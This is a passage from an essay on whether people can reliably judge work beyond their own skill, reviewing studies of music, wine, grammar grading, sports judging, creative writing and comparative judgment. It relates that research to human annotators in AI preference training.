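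The people in that last experiment were mostly students, and it is safe to assume that hardly any could have reached the early rounds of an international competition. Both players in each pair were far better than the participants, who still picked the better one about two times in three. This is better evidence that people can rank work above their own level than anything in the painting or wine studies. By the calculation used for memory tests, picking the better player was about as hard as choosing "collar" over "shirt".

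The two versions used different performers and different listeners, so something other than the size of the gap might explain the contrast. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality* by giving the same 155 Japanese participants both kinds of pair. They also added competitions on the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk lute. From sound alone, participants did worse than chance at telling first from second place on the piano, but better than chance at telling first from a lower place. On the shamisen, they beat chance even for first against second. But most scores were only slightly above 50%, and participants judged the widely separated pianists no better from sound than from silent video, unlike in the American study, where sound had an advantage.

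Chiba and colleagues also corrected a claim by Mehr and colleagues, who had said their own comparison of winners with runners-up failed to reproduce Tsay's result. In that comparison, people judging from silent video did no better than chance, but they still did significantly better than people judging from sound, which is the contrast Tsay had reported.

The newest experiment supports Tsay. Vogt and colleagues used videos of violinists playing the same passage, filmed from similar angles, to rule out the possibility that camera work had revealed the winners. Their 104 participants picked the winner out of three 50.5% of the time from silent video and 35.1% of the time from sound. Professional violinists and violists did better than the others when they could only listen, but there were only six of them. Other attempts to reproduce Tsay's result have failed. The 96 novices in *Musical Novices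 Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (Wilbiks and Yi, 2022) picked the winner from Tsay's silent ensemble videos 35.0% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

One sensible reading, suggested in The Conversation soon after Tsay's paper appeared, is that people fall back on looks when the choice is hard. Choosing among finalists is very hard, especially from six-second clips, and nobody in these experiments heard a whole piece.

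### How far apart do two works have to be?

These studies allow a rough test of whether people who do not make a kind of work can tell good work from poor work more reliably than excellent work from good work.

| Choice | Judged by | Correct | Chance | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional abstract or one by a child or animal | Looking | About 60–70% | 50% | Hawley-Dolan and Winner |
| Competition winner or eliminated player | Sound | 68% | 50% | Mehr and colleagues |
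| Competition winner or runner-up | Sound | 45% | 50% | Mehr and colleagues |
| Top-ten orchestra or regional or university orchestra | Sound | 53% | 50% | Tsay |
| Odd glass out, good and bad vintages | Taste | 41% | 33% | Weil |

The painting and competition results fit the idea, as does the finding that Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. The last two rows do not fit. In Tsay's 2014 orchestra experiment with 172 people, those who only listened could not reliably tell some of the best orchestras in the world from regional and university ones, although those who watched silent video were right 64.3% of the time. Weil's tasters mostly missed a difference that Parker thought was huge.

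The idea is more useful if we suppose that each judge has a smallest difference they can perceive, which depends on the material and probably on practice. People can rank work that differs by more than this, even if they could make neither example. When the difference is smaller, they guess or go by something else, such as a pianist's gestures. Requiring only that the gap be wide for the judge, and not just for experts, would be nearly circular, because it wouldn't explain which differences a judge can detect.

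These results suggest that an essayist whose own work deserves a 4 out of 10 can probably do better than guess between a 7 and a 9, since listeners made a comparable choice between pianists correctly about two times in three. We can't assume the same for an 8.5 and a 9. The kind of difference also matters. If the 9 is better because the 7 contains a subtle fallacy, an essayist who cannot spot the fallacy is in the same position as Weil's tasters, even if a logician sees a large gap between the essays.

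### Is there anything to be right about?

The correct answers in these experiments are all open to dispute. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it favoured the professional painter's work, or agreed with a critic's score or a jury's vote. A sceptic will say that no better measure is available, because taste has no standard beyond people's own judgments.

Hume knew the sceptic's objection that beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind, so "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right". He replied that nobody really believes this when two works differ greatly in quality. Claiming that John Ogilby, a minor poet, was the equal of Milton would seem as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He thought people treat all tastes as equal only when the works are nearly equal. Hume also pointed out that Homer had pleased readers in Athens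 and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, which fashion could hardly explain. He concluded that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have the five marks.

Hume's standard of taste is hard to identify. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, notes that Hume seems to offer several standards, including rules, the decisions of critics, an ideal spectator and the test of time, though he suggests throughout that there is only one. These could lead to different judgments of the same poem.

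Hume's reply also risks being circular, if we recognise good critics by their liking for good art and good art by the approval of good critics. He can partly avoid this because some of the marks of a good critic can be checked separately. Anyone can find out whether a critic has had practice, and Hodgson's three glasses from one bottle are a fair test of delicacy. But the key in the barrel shows only that Sancho's kinsmen could taste iron and leather, not that a trace of them makes a wine worse. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that the real problem is why anyone else should care what such critics enjoy. An untrained drinker who likes the cheaper bottle could reasonably ask the same question.

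People can dispute even the judgments Hume thought were easy. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton, but many readers today would put Bunyan above Addison.

The objection that people cannot judge what they cannot make applies more strongly to an assistant's medical advice than to its poetry. Whether a patient's rash clears up does not depend on what annotators think of the advice, so they may prefer advice that fails. The quality of a haiku, however, may consist only in what well-prepared readers come to prefer. If so, a model whose haiku those readers prefer to any human poet's writes better haiku than any human.

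Hume gave up on a single ranking of the very best work. He thought that a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that such preferences come from age and temperament, not from any fault of judgment. If he was right, two annotators who disagree about two excellent poems may both be judging well, and collecting more comparisons will show which poem is more popular without establishing that it is better.

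## Does skill at making something improve skill at judging it?

The listeners who picked the better pianist about two times in three presumably could not have played as well as either one. So people can judge some things they cannot do. But those experiments did not show whether the listeners would have judged better if they had played better, and premise 1 depends partly on that. If judging takes the same knowledge as making, people who make poor work will judge poorly, and they may not be able to judge work far above their own level.

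Researchers have studied this question by comparing people with different levels of skill at a task. Even a strong link between skill at making and skill at judging would not prove that nobody can judge work beyond their own ability, because weak makers might be somewhat less accurate about all work, good and bad, and still do better than guessing.

### Grading other people's grammar

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that in many fields the skill of making something is the same as the skill of judging it. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences, and for the same reason will not notice when other people do. In their third study, 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question had part of a sentence underlined, and the student decided whether it was correct or which of four other wordings should replace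 it. The average score was 13.3.

A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2, and the 19 in the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4. They gave each student five classmates' completed tests, with a typical spread of scores, and asked how many questions each classmate had got right. On average, these estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong ones by about 1.8.

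A correlation of this kind is what judge accuracy means, and there is a simple way to turn it into the chance of putting two works in the right order. If the grades and the true scores both follow bell curves, then:

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(judge accuracy) / π

That gives roughly 62% for the weak students and 73% for the strong ones. Students who were better at grammar were also better at judging it, but with 36 graders and five tests each, the difference was barely statistically significant.

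The 62% is more encouraging for the ceiling argument than Kruger and Dunning's theory might suggest. The weak students had scored about 9 themselves, and the tests they graded averaged about 13, so they were mostly grading work above their own level. They did not need any special talent for judging to do this. Suppose that a student uses their own answers as the key, and 9 of those 20 answers are right. A classmate gets a point wherever the two agree, which includes questions where both made the same mistake. If all the questions are equally hard, the expected grades are:

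| Classmate's true score | Grade if people choose wrong answers at random | Grade if everyone who errs makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| 13 | 6.8 | 9.7 |

In the middle column, the grades are far too low, but the better test still gets the higher one. The key contains enough right answers to separate the two classmates, and the marker's mistakes mostly differ from everyone else's. In the last column, the marker rewards common mistakes and prefers the worse test. So a judge who knows no more than they use in their own work can sometimes correctly rank work that is better than their own, but not if their errors are the common ones. Many errors in English are common, such as "between you and I".

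However, we can learn little from this experiment about people who write badly but read well, because the students never wrote anything. They took a multiple-choice test, which is already a kind of judging. Grading it meant answering the same questions again, so there was almost no room for a generation–verification gap.

Kruger and Dunning claim that the two skills go together in fields such as grammar, where knowing what is right is enough to do it, but not in every field. Many people, such as coaches, understand basketball very well but cannot dunk, and art appraisers can value fine calligraphy without having the steady hand to produce it. Writing a poem falls somewhere between grammar and calligraphy. It doesn't require a steady hand, but the writer has to find the words, and being able to recognize good ones may not be enough for that.

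Their fourth study comes closer to showing cause and effect. Students solved ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter of the 140 students got 0.3 of them right on average. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes with a packet explaining how to test such rules, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then went back over their own answers and marked which were right. Among the weakest students, those who had read the packet marked 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and the others only 3.5, which is worse than chance because they had been confident in answers that were nearly all wrong. Learning the method improved their judgment. But the students learned it from an explanation, so someone might learn to judge in the same way without ever practising the task.

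### The disputed part of the paper

The paper is famous for a different result, the "Dunning–Kruger effect", which is about how people rate themselves. The weakest students in the grammar study did better than only 10% of their classmates but thought they had done better than 61%. Statisticians and psychologists have criticised the effect heavily.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn't What You Think It Is*, a Scientific American essay by a mathematics professor, describes a simulation of 1,154 imaginary people with random test scores and random self-ratings. The bottom quarter scored at the 12.5th percentile on average, but their self-ratings averaged the 50th, as everyone else's did. They therefore appeared to overestimate themselves by 37.5 points, although the simulation did not model any psychology. Real people also tend to think they are above average, which makes the effect look larger.

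McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 people complete visual patterns by choosing between two pieces, then say how sure they were of each choice. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good performers, and the researchers concluded that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact. Poor performers' confidence was also a worse guide to which of their answers were right, but only because they had less information to go on, which they used about as efficiently as anyone else.

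These criticisms do not undermine the grading result. The graders estimated other people's scores, and Kruger and Dunning compared those estimates with the actual scores. If anything, chance should have narrowed the difference between the groups, because some students probably scored in the bottom quarter through bad luck and knew more grammar than their scores indicated.

### Players, coaches and referees

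Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed people films of free throws that stopped at different moments, and asked whether the ball would go in. Professional players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had comparable experience of watching basketball but could not play it at a high level. The players did better even when the clip ended before the ball left the shooter's hands, so they seem to have been reading the shooter's body. These predictions can be checked against whether the ball went in, whereas a jury's verdict on a pianist is open to dispute.

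Later studies make the advantage look smaller. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action anticipation*, point out that Aglioti and colleagues let people answer "I do not know". Someone who can't tell whether a shot will go in will be right about half the time by always guessing, but only about a quarter of the time by answering "I do not know" on half of the shots. The players may have scored higher partly because they were more willing to give a definite answer.

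Li and Feng's 88 participants had to predict whether each shot would go in or miss. They were college players, recreational players and men who did no sport, and the three groups did not differ significantly overall. The college players beat the non-athletes, by 71% to 59%, only when the pictures continued until the ball was falling towards the basket. The college players also predicted more often that a shot would go in. They were right about 69% of the shots that went in, compared with 60% for the non-athletes, but about only 42% of the misses, compared with 48%. Since half of the shots missed, the college players were right 55.5% of the time overall and the non-athletes 54%.

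This result makes it risky to rely heavily on the earlier study, but does not refute it. Li and Feng tested college players rather than professionals, and a series of still pictures may leave out the movements that professionals notice. They also had no group like the coaches, who had watched a great deal but could not play as well.

Gymnastics judges are a closer match for annotators, because their job is to rate how well someone does something. The sport psychologist Alexandra Pizzera had 58 judges rate 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam, and the judges who could perform the skill themselves rated it more accurately. Pizzera and colleagues later had 35 judges rate a vault. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) reports that judges who had performed the vault themselves looked more often at the gymnasts' legs but judged no better than the rest.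 Judges with a higher judging licence did judge better.

Even the first result has an obvious alternative explanation. Judges who can perform a difficult skill on the beam have probably also spent years in gyms watching other people attempt it. Pizzera did not randomly assign who learned the skill, so watching others may have improved their judging more than performing the skill did.

In rugby, judging experience seems to matter more than playing experience. Ziv and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine elite referees, nine trainee referees and nine experienced players who had never refereed watched ten scrums and chose among four decisions. The two groups of referees were right 53–58% of the time and the players 39%. The players had not practised deciding who had broken the rules. Judging experience also goes with accuracy in aerobic gymnastics. *Professional Experience Moderates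 Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that international judges with an average of 14.5 years' experience scored more accurately than national judges with two. The study did not measure how good the judges were at gymnastics.

In *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data*, Hirosawa, Kato and colleagues (2023) compared three figure-skating judges with three skaters, all of whom had passed a skating test that includes the double axel. They scored 30 double axels from the 2019 World Championships on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups were off by about one point on average, and the difference between them was not significant. Hirosawa and colleagues had deliberately matched the groups on the skating test and expected them to be equally accurate. The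 experiment doesn't show whether the ability to skate affects judging, because it included no judge who had never landed the jump.

Researchers can separate the effects of doing from those of watching by teaching people a movement they cannot see. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) describes an experiment in which Antonino Casile and Martin Giese taught blindfolded participants an unusual walk, with the arms swinging out of their normal time with the legs. Participants then watched moving dots that traced different walks. They became better at picking out the one they had learned, and those who had learned it best were also the best at recognising it. Doing something can therefore improve perception without any extra watching. It would take another experiment to show that it also helps people judge which of two walks is better.

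### Poets and circus performers

AI assistants mostly produce text, so evidence from creative writing is more relevant to them than evidence from movement. In 2008 James Kaufman and colleagues asked ten experts in poetry and 106 college students to rate the creativity of 205 haiku on science-fiction themes. The experts' average ratings correlated with the students' at only 0.22. If the experts' average is the true standard, the students' average would put two poems in the right order about 57% of the time. Random error by individual students can hardly explain this, because averaging over 106 people removes most of it, so the students as a group seem to have valued different things from the experts.

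A year later Kaufman and colleagues did the same with short stories and found a correlation of 0.71, equivalent to about 75%. Perhaps most students had read many stories but few poems of this kind. If so, the experts' advantage with poems may come from reading poetry more than from writing it. The experts had done both, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. It also treats the experts' judgments as correct by definition.

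In a 2016 study, Justin Berg asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences. He then compared their forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 audience members, a standard that did not depend on experts. Creators predicted the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but had no such advantage with their own. A laboratory experiment in the same paper suggested that coming up with ideas makes people better at forecasting which new ideas will succeed.

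Of the studies of creative work here, Berg's most directly supports the view that making helps judging. Circus managers choose acts for a living, much as annotators choose answers, and must have seen a great many of them, yet the creators predicted popularity better than the managers did. Popularity is not quite the same as quality, though, and the creators' advantage doesn't mean that the managers were guessing.

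People can also fail to recognise good work that they have just produced. Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe had people brainstorm ideas and then choose their best ones. The chosen ideas were generally no more creative than a random selection. This gap between making and judging is the opposite of the one the ceiling argument requires, since people produced better ideas than the ones they picked.

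This is partly because people preferred ideas that seemed practical and desirable to original ones. When the experimenters told them to choose creative ideas, they chose more creative ones but were less satisfied with their choices. If the aim was to find something that would work, the choices they made without this instruction may have been sensible. Annotators face the same problem when a developer asks which answer is "better" without saying in what way.

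Annotators have one advantage over the brainstormers and the circus creators, because they did not write the answers they compare. The creators' forecasts lost their advantage in accuracy when the act was their own, so how well people judge their own work may understate how well they would judge someone else's.

### Does poor drawing come from poor seeing?

Many people can see that their drawing of a friend looks nothing like the friend. A natural explanation is that they see accurately but lack the hand skill to draw what they see. In 1997 Dale Cohen and Susan Bennett tested this explanation and three others: that people misperceive the object, choose the wrong parts of it to draw, or misperceive the drawing.

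Cohen and Bennett studied why people make errors when they draw an object. Poor hand control contributed very little, since people could trace a photograph accurately. Poor choices about what to draw were also a minor cause, and the errors did not come from people misperceiving their own drawings. By elimination, the main cause was probably misperception of the object. This conclusion could be wrong if Cohen and Bennett overlooked another possible cause.

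If they are right, people who draw badly do have a problem with seeing, but they can still see well enough to judge the result. Drawing a nose means working out which lines on flat paper will look like one, and knowing what a nose is like can get in the way. Someone comparing the finished portrait with the sitter doesn't have to work out the lines.

In 2001, Aaron Kozbelt compared art students with people who had no art training. The art students were better at drawing and at visual tasks such as recognising blurred pictures and finding simple shapes hidden in more complicated ones. Their advantage on the visual tasks disappeared when Kozbelt adjusted for drawing skill, but they still drew better when he adjusted for performance on the visual tasks. Learning to draw seems to include learning to see better, along with something else, such as technique, that a critic could do without.

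The study gives some reason to doubt that an untrained viewer sees everything in a drawing that an artist sees. But it cannot show that drawing lessons caused the better vision, because people who notice shapes easily may be more likely to go to art school. The participants also did not judge which of two drawings was better.

### "What I cannot create, I do not understand"

Those words are from the physicist Richard Feynman. West and colleagues quote them at the start of *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), the best-known comparison of people and AI models on this question. They argue that people nearly always have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level, whereas AI models can learn to produce it without the same understanding.

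"The Generative AI Paradox" (2023) compared people with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation, summarising an article and answering questions that need common sense. Each task had one version that asked for a written answer and another that asked for a choice from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. On seven, both models did.

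People also coped better with difficult choices. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the wrong ones were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high. When the researchers asked people to choose between answers written by GPT-4 and by humans, they often preferred GPT-4's, commonly because these were longer, more elegant or more informative.

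People could reliably pick out right answers in tasks where a machine wrote better answers than people did. This seems to support the ceiling argument, but the human writers and judges were different people. The human answers came with the datasets, while the judges were workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. If the workers could write better than the people who wrote those answers, the results would show a gap between judging and writing that no single person has.

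The same problem affects a finding that seems to support Feynman. West and colleagues report that people tended to choose answers well on the same tasks where they wrote answers well, and that this link was weaker in GPT-4. The link in people could arise because some tasks are easy, and it doesn't tell us whether the people who write best also choose best.

In another part of the study, workers answered multiple-choice questions about passages that the models had written, and did so more accurately than the models. West and colleagues note that writing such passages could have been hard for the workers. So the workers probably understood text that they could not have written. But they only had to find correct answers, not rank one good passage above another.

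### Testing the same person twice

An experiment that measures the gap between a person's writing and judging skill must have the same people do both, and needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judges. Explanations would suit this because a good one teaches its readers something. Suppose 300 people each have 20 minutes to explain how a vaccine works, and do the same for several other topics. The experimenters then give each explanation to a group of new readers and test what they learned. A writer's best results give a rough measure of their production level.

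Some weeks later, the same 300 people compare pairs of explanations they didn't write, on new topics, and say which would teach a reader more. Everyone should see the same pairs. An explanation may be better than anything a weak writer could produce but worse than a strong writer's usual work, so the experimenters can compare how the two groups judge the same pair.

If judging depends on the skill of making, the weak writers should do little better than guess when both explanations are above their own level, while the strong writers should still rank those pairs correctly. If judging depends on how far apart the explanations are, as the piano experiments suggest, both groups should do well on pairs that differ a lot and badly on pairs that are close. The weak writers might also be a little less accurate on every pair, but the ceiling argument could still hold if they did better than chance.

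The experimenters could then randomly assign the participants to three groups. One would practise writing explanations for a month, another would spend the same time judging explanations and finding out how much readers learned from each, and the third would do neither. If only the writing practice improved people's rankings, that would be strong evidence that judging depends on making. If the judging practice worked just as well, as the rugby referees give some reason to expect, developers could train better annotators without teaching them to write.

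## Are people better at comparing, scoring or explaining?

In preference training, annotators choose between answers, but in many of the experiments above people gave scores. Tasters rated wines, students rated haiku, and Kruger and Dunning's graders estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. If people judge better when they compare, annotators can judge better than those experiments suggest. They also don't have to explain their choices, which is an advantage if Polanyi was right that connoisseurs often cannot say what they base their judgments on.

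### Perceived quality and noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who compare the same two samples of handwriting several times do not always choose the same one. He inferred that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and he described these impressions with a bell curve. S is a sample's typical perceived quality, and σ is the spread of impressions around it. Sample A wins whenever it makes the better impression at that moment, so:

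P(A beats B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The chance of preferring A therefore grows with the difference in perceived quality divided by the noise in the judgment. In the simplest version, the impressions of the two samples each have a spread of 1 and vary independently (r = 0), so the noise is √2. The odds of choosing "collar" over "shirt" come from this calculation. A reader would prefer the better of two essays 92% of the time if they were two units apart, 76% if one unit apart and 56% if 0.2 apart. The Bradley–Terry formula for reward models is nearly the same but uses a slightly different curve.

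The term r is there because a reader's mood can affect both samples. Someone who feels generous may overrate both essays, and in a comparison the two errors cancel. If r were 0.5, the better of two essays one unit apart would win 84% of the time instead of 76%. If the reader marks the essays on different days, the errors don't cancel. Marks from different people have a similar problem. A strict marker may give a good essay a lower mark than a lenient marker gives a bad one, even if the two markers would agree on every comparison.

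Thurstone thought r would be close to zero for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, partly because an unusually fine sample makes the one beside it look a little worse. So comparing may do more to remove differences between judges than to make any one judge more consistent. He also warned against applying the law to a group split by prejudices about particular features. If half the readers love rhyme and half hate it, a rhyming poem will win about half its comparisons and look average, even though no reader thinks it is average.

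The scale measures only perceived quality. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit "frankly subjective". The method allows checks of internal consistency, he added, but the panel of sweet-wine lovers would pass them.

### Calculus answers and people who know no calculus

Teachers have used comparisons to mark school and university work. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Jones and Alcock gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes to explain the properties of an unusual function on one side of paper. Each student then judged about 20 pairs of anonymous answers online, choosing the answer in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The students had no marking scheme, although a list of hints for preparing had told them to consider things such as whether every statement was correct.

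Two other groups, experts and novices, compared the same 168 answers. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates. The novices were nine postgraduates in other subjects who had never studied calculus and could not have answered the question. A statistical model similar to Thurstone's turned each group's choices into a ranking. The last column below shows the correlations converted using the same formula as for the grammar graders.

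| Rankings | Correlation | Chance of putting two answers in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the experts and the other | 0.86 | 83% |
| One half of the students and the other | 0.72 | 76% |
| Students and experts | 0.77 | 78% |
| Novices and experts | 0.64 | 72% |

The students did well as a group, even though they were still learning the material. One of them complained that at least half of the answers wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and that whoever believed this would mark correct answers down. This common error evidently did not ruin the ranking. But Jones and Alcock did not report whether students who wrote good answers judged better than those who wrote bad ones. Students could not judge their own work fairly. The software accidentally showed students their own answer 29 times, and they chose it every time. The researchers left those choices out.

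The novices are the more interesting group for the ceiling argument, because every competent answer was far beyond anything they could write. They still ranked the answers much better than chance, but when interviewers asked them to explain some choices, they talked only about presentation, such as clear diagrams and a sensible order. The size of the scanned file, a crude measure of length, correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings. By a rough calculation, the correlation between novices and experts would still be about 0.55 among answers of equal length, so length explains only part of their agreement. Neatness and layout might explain much of the rest.

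The novices' choices also fitted a single ranking more consistently than any other group's, scoring 0.97 on an index where the two halves of the experts scored 0.93 and 0.89. The novices seem to have judged very reliably something that overlaps with mathematical understanding. Students who understand more probably tend to write more under time pressure and set it out better. A long, neat answer with a false claim about continuity would probably have fooled the novices, and a language model can easily write one.

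None of these groups gave scores, so the experiment cannot show that comparing works better than scoring. Jones and Wheadon (2015) tested this more directly. They again found acceptable reliability and validity when students compared each other's work without criteria, but poor results with a method based on judging each piece by itself. This fits Thurstone's account, since students are unlikely to share a sense of what deserves 60 out of 100.

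### Reasons for liking jam

Explaining a preference may also change it. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports an experiment in which 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote their reasons for liking or disliking each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. At those correlations, the students who analysed their reasons would put two jams in the experts' order roughly 54% of the time, and the others roughly 69% of the time.

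Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences if left alone, and that thinking about reasons can shift those preferences towards whatever reasons come to mind. A student might like a jam for a flavour that is hard to describe, but write about its lumps because they are easier to describe, and then rate the jam as if the lumps were what mattered. Similarly, an annotator might prefer a poem for its rhythm, but explain the preference by citing a fact about helium in the poem, and then judge the poem by that fact.

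In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Again, those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, as did those who had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that considering many attributes makes the options seem more alike. This is a worry for anyone who asks annotators to fill in a long form about each answer.

The jam study is weaker than its reputation. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that most participants tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have been explaining faded or muddled memories. In an early version of the experiment, people who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but only five people did this. Experts can also explain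 their preferences without apparent harm to their judgment, perhaps because they have the vocabulary.

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a related claim, that people choose better between complex options after a few minutes of distraction than after careful thought, but several attempts to replicate it have failed. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had thought about it or not. That counts against the idea that people judge better unconsciously, but the experiment didn't test whether writing down reasons makes people's preferences worse. The jam experiment doesn't show that comparing works better than scoring, because the students who agreed well with the experts were rating the jams.

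### What the rubrics missed

Developers now often train models with rubrics, which are written criteria that another language model applies, or with programs that check answers. If rubrics captured everything people prefer, good rubrics could replace comparisons. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much rubrics leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of them from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgments for their own purposes, for example when accepting a paper, awarding a prize or upvoting a joke.

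They then predicted these judgments in three ways. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change fixes a failing test. The second added rubrics, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. The third, the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgments, with the criteria scores as extra information. Accuracy is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a text that people favoured than to one they did not, so guessing gets 0.5.

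For stories on a Reddit writing forum, programs and rubrics together reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

The other 43% is the articulability gap. It could be too large for two reasons, and most of the paper's methods deal with them.

One possibility is that the researchers had not found enough criteria. Language models proposed criteria in repeated rounds after looking at examples, and on the Reddit stories accuracy rose from 0.607 with eight criteria to 0.665 with 144. To estimate what more searching would add, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round raised accuracy by G, and μ is the chance that the next proposal will be new, then:

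further gain ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added 0.004 and one proposal in five was new, further rounds would add at most 0.001. This bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, with a separate allowance for rare exceptions. When the researchers cut their searches short at 30 different points, the later gains stayed within the bound every time. For the Reddit stories, they estimated that accuracy would level off at 0.668.

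Alternatively, the full model may have learned clues unrelated to quality. For example, if horror prompts attract more first-person stories and also more votes, a model may learn to reward first-person narration. As the researchers corrected for 70 such clues in the story data, the full model's accuracy fell from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. At that limit, the criteria would capture about 73% of the predictable preference, so a much smaller gap would remain. Improving the wording of the criteria and using a stronger model to apply them did not close the gap on any task.

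Criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61–85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. The kind of judgment also made a difference:

| What people decided | Share captured by programs and rubrics |
|---|---|
| Which stories to put on best-of lists | All of it |
| Which jokes to upvote on Reddit | About 85% |
| Which papers to give prizes | 64% |
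| Which papers to accept | 61% |
| Which papers to cite | 58% |
| Which stories to upvote on Reddit | 57% |

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The mathematics results were also surprising. Programs that checked formulas and proofs were barely better than guessing at predicting which answers people on a question-and-answer site had accepted, while rubrics reached about 0.65. Even in mathematics, people seem to reward clarity and persuasiveness as well as correctness.

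The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, norms that a community shares but changes too often to write down. But people in a crowd may also follow one another, and the researchers acknowledge that citation counts measure attention.

They caution that the gap does not prove tacit knowledge, because it includes anything the full model could learn from the judgments that these particular criteria missed. Language models proposed many of the criteria and applied all of the rubrics, and no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. Two people who read texts with large gaps could name some qualities the texts shared, including clear writing, a twist and novelty. So part of the gap may come from qualities that people can name but cannot easily define well enough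 for a language model to detect.

The study shows that people's choices can contain a pattern that a model can learn but a long list of criteria misses. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For accepted mathematics answers, the ratio was only 1.4. However, the pattern need not reflect quality, because a shared liking for fashionable work would produce the same kind of gap.

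It is also unclear whether paid annotators would reveal as much. Spangher and colleagues suspect that people who know they are being observed rely on preferences they can put into words, and recommend learning from real-world choices rather than returning to collecting comparisons. The jam experiment gives some reason to be less pessimistic, because students who rated jams in a laboratory without analysing their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts.

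### How much better, and why

Comparisons let people with different standards for a "7" contribute to the same ranking, and let them act on preferences they cannot explain. But a single choice does not show whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. Many choices give some idea of the size of the difference, but only relative to how much people's impressions vary. Thurstone's paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which one difference in quality is one and a half times as large as another, yet people notice each 71% of the time, because their impressions of the samples with the larger difference vary more. An answer that is much better but hard to assess could therefore look only a little better.

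Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators how much better the preferred answer was, and some developers also ask annotators why they preferred it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released for training reward models. Annotators rated the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

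Grading the comparisons raises the same problem as scoring, because annotators may use the grades differently. Annotators from one supplier mostly called the winner "better", while those from another gave more cautious verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first supplier may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the prompts also differed, which may explain part of the gap. They also discarded comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely, partly because such tasks might be too subjective. This makes the data more reliable, but it could also remove cases where good judges have different tastes.

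If annotators don't give reasons, a reward model has to infer what they liked from many examples. When an annotator chooses a poem because it has the elements in the right order, despite its uneven rhythm, the choice is equally good evidence that they liked the order and that they liked the rhythm. A written reason would show which one they liked, provided that it was the real reason. Asking for it only after the annotator has chosen might protect the choice from the effect that Wilson and Schooler found, but annotators who know they will have to explain their choice may still pick the answer that is easier to defend.

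## How can a judge who cannot write raise the quality of what is written?

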